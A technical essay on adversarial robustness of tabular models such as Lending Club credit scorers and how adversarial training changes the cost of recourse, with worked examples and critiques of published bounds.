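A categorical feature such as housing status cannot change by a fraction. Models usually represent it with one column per value, set to 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the others. Switching from renter to owner changes two columns by 1 each, a distance of 1 in ℓ∞, 1.41 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. An ℓ∞ radius below 1 therefore rules out every category switch, while a radius of 1 allows every categorical feature to switch at once and every rescaled numeric feature to move across its whole range.

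*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (Silva, Maia and colleagues, 2026) treats an altered row as invalid if a categorical feature has a fractional value, two active values or none. It also sets a distance threshold for each dataset, equal to twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the numerical features' absolute medians, and gives less weight to attacks beyond it. With three categorical features and two numerical features whose medians are 0.4 and 0.3, the threshold is 6.7, enough to switch all three categories. Subtracting the median from each numerical feature would lower the threshold to 6 without changing what the rows describe, so this rule also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale.

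Some combinations of values in tabular data are impossible. A web address cannot be shorter than the host name it contains, and a loan's monthly instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts an attack as failed if it breaks such a rule. One of its networks rejected 69.5% of Lending Club defaulters. An attack that ignored the rules left this figure unchanged, but one that followed them lowered it to 7.9%, so testing with only the first attack would have made the network look robust when it was not.

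The cost of a change also differs by feature. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, replace the radius with a budget in dollars. For home-loan applications they assume that a new email address costs $0.10, a new phone number $10, a temporary transfer of a car $100 and a fake diploma $1,000. Raising an outside credit score from x to x′, on a scale from 0 to 1, costs

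$10,000 × log₂((1 − x)/(1 − x′))

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs $10,000, as does going from 0.9 to 0.95. Unlike a radius, these prices make the assumptions explicit, though they are rough guesses.

### Lending Club loans in 2026

Niewzwaag and colleagues trained three kinds of model on a Lending Club dataset of nearly 400,000 loans. Their attacks change only features an applicant could change, such as income and debt-to-income ratio. Their adversarial training used a mix of 80% unaltered cases and 20% attacked ones, which is milder than the min-max objective. The table shows results on unaltered test data before and after adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), with balanced accuracy calculated from their figures.

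| Model | Clean accuracy | Defaulters refused | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.3% → 83.1% | 75.8% → 71.0% | 79.9% → 78.5% |
| Neural network | 81.5% → 84.8% | 77.3% → 68.4% | 79.9% → 78.6% |
| Transformer | 82.4% → 84.6% | 75.9% → 68.4% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that robustness need not reduce clean performance in the two larger models, but accuracy rose mainly because these models approved more people in a dataset where about 80% of borrowers repay. After FGSM training, the neural network approved about 4,300 more of the roughly 62,600 test loans. About 3,200 of these borrowers repaid and 1,100 defaulted. A lender loses money on these extra loans if a default costs more than about three times what a repaid loan earns.

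The gain in robustness is also doubtful. After FGSM training, logistic regression refused 71.0% of defaulters on unaltered data and 86.8% under the FGSM attack. A true worst-case attack could never raise this share. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognise. Only defaulters receive this shift, so the model can use it to identify them. Its absence may then count as evidence of repayment, which would explain why the models approve more unaltered applications.

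The DeepFool attack avoids the fixed shift by looking for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. Under DeepFool, FGSM training raised the share of defaulters refused from 56.2% to 74.5% for logistic regression but lowered it from 75.1% to 62.9% for the neural network.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is trained on many synthetic tables. To classify rows in a new table, it reads a context of up to several thousand labelled rows from that table, with no further training. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested two such models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, on data about Lending Club loans, possible phishing URLs and intensive-care patients.

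The strongest attack in this work, the Constrained Adaptive Attack, combines a gradient search with a genetic algorithm and keeps the altered data within the rules of each table. It is applied only to the critical class, which consists of defaulters, phishing addresses and patients who died. "Robust accuracy" here is therefore the share of that class the model still identifies correctly under attack, and a credit model that refused every applicant would score 100%.

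The most effective defence left the model's weights alone and replaced rows in the context with attacked versions.

| Table | Model | Clean accuracy | Critical class caught under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | TabPFNv2 | 68.1% → 67.5% | 9.0% → 41.2% |
| Lending Club | TabICL | 68.1% → 68.0% | 10.2% → 39.6% |
| Phishing | TabPFNv2 | 96.4% → 95.3% | 25.2% → 69.4% |
| Phishing | TabICL | 96.4% → 95.7% | 20.2% → 75.6% |
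| Intensive care | TabPFNv2 | 85.8% → 85.4% | 30.8% → 51.5% |
| Intensive care | TabICL | 83.6% → 81.5% | 30.5% → 54.7% |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.1 points, while the share caught under attack rose by 21 to 55 points. Adversarial training of the weights had a much smaller effect, raising that share from 9.0% to only 12.0% for TabPFNv2 on Lending Club. For TabICL, it raised clean accuracy to 70.3% but lowered the share of defaulters refused without an attack from 60.5% to 54.8%.

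### TabularBench

Simonetto and colleagues compare five neural networks designed for tables, using the same attack at an ℓ2 size of 0.5. Their Lending Club table has 1.2 million loans, 20% of which ended in default. With standard training, the network called RLN has an accuracy of 64.1% and refuses 68.5% of defaulters. It therefore approves (64.1 − 0.201 × 68.5)/0.799 = 63.0% of good borrowers, and its balanced accuracy, again calculated from their figures, is 65.7%.

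| Network | Clean accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Defaulters refused under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 63.3% → 59.0% | 65.8% → 64.5% | 7.9% → 70.3% |
| RLN | 64.1% → 62.8% | 65.7% → 65.2% | 0.0% → 63.0% |
| VIME | 64.5% → 65.1% | 65.5% → 65.3% | 2.4% → 10.4% |
| STG | 64.6% → 78.8% | 65.1% → 55.7% | 53.6% → 12.1% |
| TabNet | 65.6% → 79.9% | 66.0% → 50.0% | 0.4% → 0.0% |

After adversarial training, TabNet's accuracy rose 14 points because it approved everyone, and STG approved nearly everyone. TabTransformer and RLN became far more robust and lost about a point or less of balanced accuracy.

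A model can also look robust because it predicts the rare outcome for almost everyone. On the intensive-care dataset, adversarial training raised the share of deaths that TabNet correctly predicted under attack from 5.3% to 58.4%. But its clean accuracy fell from 77.7% to 10.4%, because it predicted death for almost every patient and 91% of patients survived.

TabTransformer, RLN and VIME did not collapse on any of these tables. They lost 0.3 to 1.2 points of clean accuracy on the phishing data, where the classes are equally common, and 0.6 to 1.6 points on the intensive care data. Adding synthetic training data sometimes made a large difference. On Lending Club, the adversarially trained VIME refused 10.4% of defaulters under attack without synthetic data and 76.8% with one kind of it. With that data, the model also refused more than half of good borrowers.

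In the two Lending Club studies, a standard model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter about 90% of the time in the 2026 study and about 72% of the time in TabularBench. Simonetto and colleagues warn that many prepared versions of this data leak information about the outcome. Leakage could explain the gap, though the two studies also use different features.

### Where the loss is small

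Before any adversarial training, Kireev and colleagues estimate how much accuracy is at stake by training two models, one on all the features and the other with every feature that an attacker could change set to zero. No permitted attack can affect the second model, so a defence less accurate than this model is not worth using.

| Table | All features | Without changeable features | Accuracy at stake |
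|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts (bot or human) | 77.5% | 77.3% | 0.2 points |
| Card payments (fraud or not) | 75.5% | 68.5% | 7.0 points |
| Home-loan applications | 68.0% | 55.6% | 12.4 points |

Dropping the features an attacker can change loses almost no accuracy on the Twitter table, so Kireev and colleagues did not test adversarial training there. On the other two tables, the loss depends on the attacker's assumed budget. A payment fraudster can change the device for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. A $10 budget covers the first two changes, and a $30 budget covers all three. Training against the $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that dropping the features was the better choice.

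For home loans, 28 of the 33 features are changeable, including the outside credit scores. Training with the same budget for every applicant did little against profit-seeking attackers, and at some settings it increased their profit. Kireev and colleagues got better results by adjusting the budget to the size of the loan, since an attacker will not spend more than the loan is worth. Training against attackers who want a profit of at least $1 million cut the attack's success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy, but it leaves out attackers who would accept a smaller profit.

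Adversarial training can also add robustness with almost no loss of accuracy when the attacker can change many features, provided that enough of the signal survives the attack. In TabularBench's network traffic dataset, the attacker can change 432 of 756 features. The standard VIME network caught 95.1% of malicious connections without an attack and 40.8% under attack. Adversarial training raised the detection rate under attack to 94.0%, left the rate without an attack unchanged, and did not increase false alarms. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 0.7% of connections are malicious, so a model that flagged none would be 99.3% accurate.

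Losses are often larger on images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 186 robust image classifiers with the best ordinary classifier and finds that the ten most robust are 6 to 21 points less accurate. That gap includes the effects of differences in model design, whereas the experiments on tabular data train the same model with and without adversarial training. A small loss can still be too much for a lender. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings* (2023) points out that in some applications even a slight drop in accuracy would cost more than the attacks it prevents.

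## When does a robust model make recourse more expensive?

Adversarial training can multiply the cost of recourse for the people a model refuses without changing any decisions, so a small loss of accuracy is a poor guide to how the training affects them. In some cases it lowers that cost. The effect depends on the norm used to measure the applicant's effort, the target score, the length of the weight vector and the relative size of the two groups.

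### Two searches for the same point

An attacker who wants a refused application approved looks for the smallest change that flips the decision:

minimise over δ:  ‖δ‖  subject to  f(x + δ) > 0

A recourse method solves the same problem, but it may measure cost differently and may only alter what the applicant can change. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares the solutions for linear scores. It mainly compares SCFE, the gradient method of Wachter and colleagues, with the DeepFool attack.

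With squared ℓ2 distance as the penalty, three steps give the SCFE recommendation for a linear model.

1. Let m = s − f(x) be the gap between the target score and the applicant's present score. A change δ raises the score by w·δ, so the objective is (w·δ − m)² + λ‖δ‖₂².
2. Any part of δ at right angles to w adds distance without changing the score. The best change is therefore a multiple of the weights, δ = a·w, and the objective becomes (a‖w‖₂² − m)² + λa²‖w‖₂².
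3. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = m/(λ + ‖w‖₂²).

The recommended change is therefore

δ = (s − f(x)) w / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

On the same model, DeepFool makes the change −f(x)w/‖w‖₂², which moves the input exactly to the decision boundary. Both methods change the features in proportion to their weights and differ only in the size of the change. If the target score is 0, the two changes approach each other as λ shrinks to zero.

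Any positive λ leaves the applicant short of SCFE's target. Pawelczyk and colleagues instead conclude that SCFE reaches its target exactly when λ = ‖w‖₂²/(‖w‖₂² − 1), a value that they note can be negative. Their first formula agrees with the one above, but they lose a factor of 1/λ when they simplify it. The standard weights in the 26-feature example have ‖w‖₂² = 13, so their condition gives λ = 1.08, at which SCFE would close 13/14.08 = 92% of the gap. Krishna and colleagues, whose bounds on recourse cost build on this work, repeat the error for linear models but use the correct form for wide networks. The link between the two methods still holds after the correction.

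Recourse methods that search for realistic profiles are similarly linked to adversarial attacks. One such method, C-CHVAE, has the same objective as the natural adversarial example attack if the two share an encoder and decoder and every feature can change.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also trained small neural networks on Adult and COMPAS and compared how attacks and recourse methods rank features by how much they change them. The average rank correlation was 0.92 to 0.97 between SCFE and two gradient attacks, and 0.98 to 1.00 between C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example attack. It was only 0.63 to 0.74 between a gradient method and one that searches for realistic profiles. The setup made agreement more likely, because C-CHVAE and the natural adversarial example attack used the same autoencoder and the recourse methods could change every feature, including age.

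Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, also regard counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks as formally equivalent. They ask why only the former seem to explain a decision, and look for the answer in the meaning of the counterfactual statement rather than in the optimisation. A change to scattered pixels means nothing to a person, but every column in a table of applicants already has a meaning, so an adversarial change to an applicant's data can read just like advice.

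### A minimum cost, but not for everyone

Hardy and colleagues expect adversarial training to raise the cost of recourse. They reason that if no change smaller than ε can alter a refusal, reversing it has a recourse cost of at least ε, provided the attack and the cost are measured in the same norm. They describe an ideal model that keeps every training case at least ε from the decision boundary.

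When the groups overlap, no useful model can eliminate recourse that takes a change smaller than the training radius. In the 26-feature example, ℓ∞ training at ε = 0.3 produces a model that refuses everyone whose strong feature is below 0. People between −0.3 and 0 can still reverse the decision with a change smaller than 0.3. They make up 6.2% of those who would repay and 8.3% of those who would default. Because the groups are equally common and the model refuses half of all applicants, these people are 14.5% of those refused. Under standard training, 35% of refused applicants can reverse the decision with a change that small.

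The choice of norm limits the argument further. A minimum change of ε in the ℓ∞ norm is also a minimum in ℓ2 and ℓ1, because a change is never smaller in those norms than in ℓ∞, but a minimum of 0.3 in ℓ2 guarantees only 0.3/√26 ≈ 0.06 in ℓ∞. Even when a minimum carries over to another norm, it increases the required change only for people who previously needed a smaller one. The average defaulter in the example already needs an ℓ2 change of 1.80 under standard training, six times the training radius, so a minimum of 0.3 makes no difference to her.

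### One applicant, three norms

The average defaulter has features −μ, that is, −1 on the strong feature and −0.3 on each of the 25 weak ones. Standard training gives the strong feature a weight of 2 and each weak one a weight of 0.6, so her score is −(2 × 1 + 25 × 0.6 × 0.3) = −6.5. Her distance from the boundary is 6.5 divided by the dual norm of the weights.

- In ℓ∞ the dual norm is 2 + 25 × 0.6 = 17, and the distance is 0.38.
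- In ℓ2 it is √(4 + 25 × 0.36) = 3.61, and the distance is 1.80.
- In ℓ1 it is the largest weight, 2, and the distance is 3.25.

After ℓ∞ training at ε = 0.3, only the strong feature has a nonzero weight, which is 1.4. Her score is −1.4, so her distance is 1.4/1.4 = 1.00 in every norm.

| Training radius | ℓ∞ distance | ℓ2 distance | ℓ1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 1.80 | 3.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1.78 | 2.67 |
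| 0.2 | 0.47 | 1.64 | 1.94 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same training more than doubles the cost of recourse in ℓ∞ and cuts it by almost half in ℓ2. Under the standard model, her shortest ℓ2 route raises the strong feature by 1 and each weak feature by 0.3. Under the robust model, she only needs to raise the strong feature by 1. The ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any one feature, so under the standard model she could raise all 26 features by 0.38 each at a cost of 0.38. Under the robust model, raising the weak features no longer helps, and she has to raise the strong feature by 1.

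The pattern for the average defaulter also holds on average across everyone each model refuses. From the standard model to the robust one, the mean ℓ∞ distance rises from 0.39 to 1.17 and the mean ℓ2 distance falls from 1.83 to 1.17.

With more weak features, the contrast can be extreme. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) studies the data of Tsipras and colleagues. In the earlier example with one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones (η = 0.03), a typical defaulter has −1 on the reliable feature and −0.03 on each weak one. If the classifier adds up the weak features, she must raise their sum by 300 to change its decision. The smallest change needed is 0.03 in ℓ∞, 3 in ℓ2 and 300 in ℓ1. If the classifier uses only the reliable feature, the smallest change needed is 1 in all three norms.

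Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can avoid this conflict on such data. Its error rates under an ℓ∞ attack of size 2η and an ℓ1 attack of size 2 average at least 50%, which is no better than giving everyone the same answer. They warn that these data are much simpler than real data. But on two image datasets, networks they trained against several kinds of attack at once usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained against each kind alone.

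An applicant who cannot change the strong feature, for example because it is her age, cannot use the shorter ℓ2 route. Under the standard model, she could still be approved by raising each weak feature by 6.5/(25 × 0.6) = 0.43. The model trained at ε = 0.3 gives those features no weight, so no change she can make would reverse its decision.

### Aiming beyond the boundary

A lender may want more than a bare pass. Suppose recourse must bring the applicant to a predicted repayment probability of 90%, which corresponds to a score of ln 9 = 2.197. For a linear model, the ℓ2 cost then has two parts:

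cost = distance to the boundary + s/‖w‖₂

The second part grows as adversarial training shortens the weights.

| Training radius | Length of weights | To the boundary | From there to 90% | Total ℓ2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 1.80 | 0.61 | 2.41 |
| 0.1 | 2.69 | 1.78 | 0.82 | 2.60 |
| 0.2 | 1.89 | 1.64 | 1.16 | 2.81 |
| 0.3 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 1.57 | 2.57 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.20 | 3.20 |
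| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 10.99 | 11.99 |

As the radius grows from 0 to 0.3, the cost of reaching the boundary falls, but the total cost rises from 2.41 to a peak, then falls to 2.57. From 0.3 to 0.9, no decision changes, yet the total climbs to about 12. The applicant would then have to raise the strong feature by 12 standard deviations, to a value that practically nobody has.

This last rise comes entirely from the scale of the score. Given the strong feature alone, the true log-odds of repayment are twice its value, so 90% of people with a value of 1.10 repay. The model trained at ε = 0.9 gives them a probability of only 55%. If the lender recalibrated the scores on unaltered data, the applicant would need to raise her strong feature from −1 to 1.10 at every radius from 0.3 upwards. That change of 2.10 is smaller than the one she would need under the standard model.

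Training against an ℓ2 attack isolates the effect of the weight vector's length, because in this example the boundary does not move. The distance to the boundary stays at 1.80, but the cost of reaching a predicted probability of 90% rises from 2.41 to 2.53 at an attack radius of 0.3 and to 5.83 at a radius of 1.53. Growing spheres and C-CHVAE stop as soon as the decision flips, so the length of the weight vector does not affect them. With SCFE, recourse under the same robust model can appear much more costly.

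### When the recommendation falls short

By the formula above, SCFE closes only a share ‖w‖₂²/(λ + ‖w‖₂²) of the gap between a person's current score and the target. This share shrinks as the weights shrink. The following results are for the average defaulter, with λ = 1 and a target of 2.197.

| Training radius | Share of the gap closed | Final score | ℓ2 distance moved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
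| 0 | 93% | 1.58 | 2.24 | approved |
| 0.3 | 66% | 0.98 | 1.70 | approved |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.60 | 1.60 | approved |
| 0.9 | 4% | −0.11 | 0.46 | refused |

In the last row the only weight is 0.2 and her score is −0.2, so the gap is 2.397. The recommended change to the strong feature is 2.397 × 0.2/(1 + 0.04) = 0.46. This raises the feature from −1 to −0.54, about halfway to the boundary, and the model refuses her again.

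The final score is positive only if

λ < s‖w‖₂ / (distance to the boundary)

Recourse therefore fails for the average defaulter at radii ε above about 0.77, and for someone twice as far from the boundary at radii above about 0.54. Validity across a population would decline gradually as ε rises, even though every refused person has a valid change available. With a target score of 0, SCFE falls short of the boundary for everyone at any positive λ.

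The distance moved falls from 2.24 to 0.46 in the table, so an average that included failed recommendations would show the cost of recourse falling. Reducing λ to 0.01 at ε = 0.9 gets her approved, with a score of 1.72, but raises the cost to 9.6. The model's small weights cause both the poor validity and the high cost, and λ determines which one occurs.

The direction of the search over λ also matters. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe raising λ until the score reaches the target, as in the original method. But in their version λ multiplies the distance, so raising it moves the score further from the target.

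### Which group is larger?

When one group is larger, shorter weights also move the boundary, as in the earlier example from Dobriban and colleagues. Suppose a single feature has variance 1 and means of 1 for people who repay and −1 for people who default. The choice of norm doesn't affect the result here, because all three norms agree when there is only one feature.

Suppose 76% of people belong to the group the model should refuse, the same share as in the Adult data. The intercept is ln(0.24/0.76) = −1.153. Standard training gives the score 2x − 1.153 and puts the boundary at 0.58. Adversarial training at ε = 0.5 halves the weight and leaves the intercept alone, which moves the boundary to 1.15. For a person at −1, the cost of recourse rises from 1.58 to 2.15. Clean accuracy is

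0.76 × Φ(boundary + 1) + 0.24 × Φ(1 − boundary)

and falls from 87.6% to 85.4%. Both trade-offs appear together, and they have the same cause.

If only 30% of people belong to the group the model should refuse, as in German Credit, the intercept is positive and the boundary moves towards the people the model refuses.

| Share who should be refused | Clean accuracy | Cost to the boundary from −1 | Cost to 90% from −1 |
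|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 87.6% → 85.4% | 1.58 → 2.15 | 2.67 → 4.35 |
| 50% | 84.1% → 84.1% | 1.00 → 1.00 | 2.10 → 3.20 |
| 30% | 86.1% → 84.6% | 0.58 → 0.15 | 1.67 → 2.35 |

In the last row, adversarial training lowers accuracy and reduces the change needed for recourse to the boundary. The average defaulter ends up only 0.15 from approval, although the training radius was 0.5. Recourse to a 90% score still requires a larger change than before, because the smaller weights have more effect than the shift of the boundary.

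*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* shows that a mild imbalance between groups can also make a robust classifier less accurate than equal groups would, once the radius is large enough. In the one-feature example, this means a radius above 0.5. Standard classifiers on such data are least accurate when the groups are equal. At ε = 0.8, the robust classifier's clean accuracy is 84.1% with equal groups but 78.5% if 60% of people belong to the refused group. With that imbalance, the cost of recourse from −1 to the boundary is 2.01, compared with 1.20 under standard training.

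### When accuracy and recourse cost move together

For two equal groups with uncorrelated features of variance 1, the average defaulter's ℓ2 distance to the boundary is w·μ/‖w‖₂, and clean accuracy is Φ of that distance. Any change in the direction of w that lowers accuracy therefore shortens the distance. In the 26-feature example, the distance falls from 1.80 to 1.00 as accuracy falls from 96.4% to 84.1%. Recourse can require a larger change as accuracy falls if the change is measured in ℓ∞, if the target lies beyond the boundary, or if the refused group is the majority.

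When adversarial training leaves the boundary in place, as ℓ2 training does in the 26-feature example, clean accuracy and the distance to the boundary don't change. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* shows that, when the groups are equal and the features uncorrelated, ℓ∞ training leaves the boundary in place only if the group means differ by the same amount in every feature where they differ at all. Real tabular data is very unlikely to have that symmetry. Even in data that does, the weights still shrink, so recourse to a fixed score above the boundary gets more expensive.

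At small radii, recourse cost can rise while accuracy barely falls, so a lender who checks only accuracy could miss the increase. The same paper proves that with equal groups, the loss of clean accuracy is at most proportional to ε² when ε is small, whereas the weights shrink in proportion to ε. At a radius of 0.1 in the 26-feature example, clean accuracy is only 0.1 points lower, but the recourse cost of reaching a 90% score is already 8% higher.

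## What has been proved about recourse from linear and wide models?

In the worked examples, adversarial training sometimes raises the cost of recourse and sometimes lowers it. Krishna and colleagues tried to prove general results: two bound the distance between the weights of a standard and a robust model, three bound the difference in recourse cost, and two compare validity. From these and their experiments, they conclude that robust models significantly increase the cost of recourse and reduce its validity. Some of the inequalities are correct, but small examples contradict several of the theorems, and none of the theorems shows whether adversarial training raises or lowers the cost or validity of recourse.

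### How far apart can the weights be?

The first lemma follows gradient descent on the logistic loss for two linear models without intercepts. Both start from the same weights, and one of them trains against ℓ∞ attacks of size ε. After T steps with learning rate η, the lemma gives

‖w_std − w_rob‖₂ ≤ Δ,  where Δ = Tη(‖x‖₂ + ε√d)

Here x is a training case and d is the number of features. The argument is sound in outline. At each step, both gradients contain x times a number between 0 and 1 in size, so these parts differ by at most ‖x‖₂. The robust gradient also pushes every weight by up to ε, which adds at most ε√d to the difference. The proof covers a single training case, but for a whole training set the average length of the cases can replace ‖x‖₂. The paper also multiplies ‖x‖₂ by the outcome y, which would make that term negative for a defaulter. It should use the absolute value of y,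 which is 1.

However, Δ is a poor measure of the effect of adversarial training. At ε = 0 the two models are identical, yet Δ is still Tη‖x‖₂. Δ also grows with every training step, although the weights usually converge. In the 26-feature example at ε = 0.3, each weight ends up 0.6 smaller than under standard training, so the true distance between the two models' weights is 0.6 × √26 = 3.06. A typical person's feature vector has a length of about 5.4 in that example, so with a learning rate of 0.1 and 10,000 steps, Δ is 1,000 × (5.4 + 1.5), or about 6,900.

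### The cost bound for linear models

For SCFE, the gradient method, Krishna and colleagues state that the recourse costs under the two models differ by at most the absolute value of

λ(2‖w_std‖₂ + Δ) / [ ‖w_std‖₂(‖w_std‖₂ − Δ) ]

The proof repeats an algebra error from Pawelczyk and colleagues that leaves an extra λ in the numerator of the recommended change. The earlier example, with f(x) = x, an applicant at −1, a target of 1 and λ = 0.1, shows the effect.

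- Without the extra λ, the applicant moves 1.82 to 0.82, as before, and the SCFE objective is 0.18² + 0.1 × 1.82² = 0.36.
- With the extra λ, the change is 0.18 and she ends at −0.82. The objective is 1.82² + 0.1 × 0.18² = 3.31, so this cannot be the minimum.

The error reverses the role of λ, so a weaker penalty on distance produces a smaller change. It also makes the bound shrink to zero as λ does, as if the two models' costs became equal.

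The proof next drops the gap s − f(x) between the target and current scores because some positive number bounds it. This would be valid only if the gap never exceeded 1. But for the average defaulter in the 26-feature example, with a target score of 2.197, the gap is 8.70 under the standard model and 3.60 under the model trained at ε = 0.3.

With both errors corrected, the cost under either model is

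|s − f(x)| × ‖w‖₂ / (λ + ‖w‖₂²)

which is always less than |s − f(x)| / ‖w‖₂. The rest of the proof uses the triangle inequality to show that the two costs differ by at most their sum. That is true of any two positive numbers, however the models were trained. It is also symmetric, so it allows either model to be the costlier one. For the average defaulter the corrected bound is 2.41 + 2.57 = 4.98. At λ = 1 the standard model's recourse costs 0.54 more than the robust model's (2.24 against 1.70), and as λ approaches zero the robust model's costs 0.16 more. Both differences lie well inside the bound.

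The last step removes the robust model's weights from the bound. By the lemma, ‖w_rob‖₂ is at least ‖w_std‖₂ − Δ, which Krishna and colleagues put in the denominator. This works only if Δ is smaller than ‖w_std‖₂. But each step of standard training lengthens the weights by at most η‖x‖₂, so

‖w_std‖₂ − Δ ≤ ‖w_start‖₂ − Tηε√d

The bound applies only if the starting weight vector is longer than Tηε√d. If training starts from zero weights, the right-hand side is negative for any positive ε, so the bound never applies.

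Pawelczyk and colleagues trained logistic regression on Adult for 50 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.002 and batches of 512 from 80% of the data. That makes about 77 steps per epoch and 3,850 in total. With 14 features and ε = 0.3, and assuming the plain gradient descent that the lemma requires, the starting weights would need a length above 3,850 × 0.002 × 0.3 × √14 ≈ 8.6. Splitting categorical features into several columns would raise this threshold. PyTorch, the library they used, starts a linear model at a length of about 0.6 by default.

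When Δ is too large, the formula takes the absolute value of a negative number, and the positive result only looks like a bound. In the 26-feature example, with Δ ≈ 6,900 and λ = 1, the formula gives 0.28, but the two costs differ by 0.54.

The corrected cost formula gives a more useful comparison than the theorem does. When λ is close to zero, recourse costs more under the robust model than under the standard one exactly when the gap shrinks proportionally less than the length of the weight vector. For the average defaulter, the gap falls to 41% of its standard value and the length to 39%, so reaching the target costs slightly more. If the target is the decision boundary itself, the gap falls to 22% and recourse costs less.

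### The cost bound for wide networks

For a very wide two-layer ReLU network, Krishna and colleagues add a term β to the earlier kernel formula, which makes the score k(x)ᵀ(K + βI)⁻¹y. The term acts as a ridge penalty, though they call it the bias of the model. The formula for their robust network is the same, except that attacked copies of the training cases replace the originals.

The theorem then bounds the difference in SCFE cost by

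1/g_std + 1/g_rob

where g is the steepness of each network's score at the applicant's features, meaning the ℓ2 length of its gradient. If the steepness is 2 under one network and 0.5 under the other, the bound is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5. The paper writes this as 2 divided by the harmonic mean of the two values.

This proof has no extra λ but again drops the gap. Dropping it is reasonable if the target is 0 and all scores lie between −1 and 1, as they may when a network learns outcomes coded as ±1. Otherwise the bound can fail. The proof treats the score as linear around the applicant, so the bound can be tested on a linear model. For the average defaulter in the 26-feature example at ε = 0.9, the bound would be 1/3.61 + 1/0.2 = 5.3. With a target of 2.197 and λ close to zero, the actual recourse costs are 2.4 and 12.0, which differ by 9.6, more than the bound allows.

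Treating the score as linear is accurate only for small changes, and recourse may need large ones. In the earlier network with one borrower at 1 who repaid and one at −1 who defaulted, the decision boundary is at 0. An applicant at −3 has a score of −2.26 and a slope of 0.60, so the linear approximation puts the boundary 3.74 away instead of 3. For an applicant at −0.5, it gives 0.52 instead of 0.50.

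The kernel formula for the robust network also needs a condition that the theorem omits. The formula is correct if the attacked copies of the training cases contain the worst changes against the trained network. Those changes depend on the result of training, so nobody can list the attacked copies beforehand.

### A wide network where robust training makes recourse cheaper

The same two borrowers show that the direction is open even when the formula is correct. In the paper's kernel, the similarity of two inputs is

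K(x, x′) = x·x′ × (π − angle between x and x′) / 2π

This kernel is simpler than the one from Hou and colleagues. With one feature, the similarity between inputs x and x′ is xx′/2 if they have the same sign and 0 if they have opposite signs.

1. Standard training uses the cases at 1 and −1. Each has a similarity of 1/2 to itself and 0 to the other, so the kernel weights are ±1/(0.5 + β). The score is a straight line through 0 with slope 0.5/(0.5 + β).
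2. An attack of size 0.2 moves the cases to 0.8 and −0.8. Each now has a similarity of 0.32 to itself, so the kernel weights are ±1/(0.32 + β) and the slope is 0.4/(0.32 + β).
3. These are the worst changes against the finished network if β is at least 0.08. With β = 0.2, for example, the robust network scores 0.62 at 0.8 and 0.92 at 1.2. The target for this borrower is 1, so moving inwards does more harm than moving outwards. No other function can have a lower penalised worst-case loss, because it would need a lower penalised loss on the two moved cases, and the robust network already has the lowest.

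The boundary is at 0 for both networks. An applicant at −0.5 who needs a score of 0.5 faces these costs:

| Ridge penalty β | Slope, standard → robust | Recourse cost, standard → robust |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.714 → 0.769 | 1.20 → 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.556 → 0.556 | 1.40 → 1.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.333 → 0.303 | 2.00 → 2.15 |

With a light ridge penalty, adversarial training makes the score steeper and lowers the cost of recourse. The attack moves each borrower closer to the boundary, so the score has to rise faster to be right there. With a heavy penalty, a steep score is penalized too much and the network becomes flatter. The theorem allows for both outcomes. At β = 0.2, it limits the difference in recourse cost to 1/0.714 + 1/0.769 = 2.7, while the actual difference is 0.05.

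### The cost bound for C-CHVAE

The theorem for C-CHVAE assumes that both models use the same autoencoder and that its decoder is L-Lipschitz, which means that moving a code by some distance moves the decoded features by at most L times that distance. If the search finds recourse at radius r_std for the standard model and r_rob for the robust one, the costs differ by at most

L(r_std + r_rob)

This result is correct, and it holds without the proof's assumption that the decoder rebuilds the applicant's features exactly from her code, which real decoders do not do. The two recommended codes are within r_std and r_rob of her code, so they are at most r_std + r_rob apart, and the decoded profiles are at most L(r_std + r_rob) apart. By the triangle inequality, the applicant's distances to the two profiles differ by at most the same amount.

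The argument closely follows a lemma by Pawelczyk and colleagues that compares C-CHVAE with an adversarial attack. It holds for any two classifiers, so it is not specific to adversarial training. It also requires running both searches to obtain the two radii, and by then the costs can be measured directly.

The bound may be very loose too. Pawelczyk and colleagues quote a formula for L that multiplies the largest number of units in a layer by the largest weight and raises the product to the power of the number of layers. For a hypothetical decoder with two layers of at most 20 ReLU units and weights of at most 0.5, the formula gives L = (20 × 0.5)² = 100. If both radii are 0.5, the bound on the difference in costs is also 100, but two people with 14 features scaled from 0 to 1 can be at most √14 ≈ 3.7 apart.

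Krishna and colleagues report that the measured cost differences on the Adult dataset fall well within their bounds. Because the bounds are symmetric around zero, this agreement is not evidence that recourse is costlier under the robust model.

### The validity theorems

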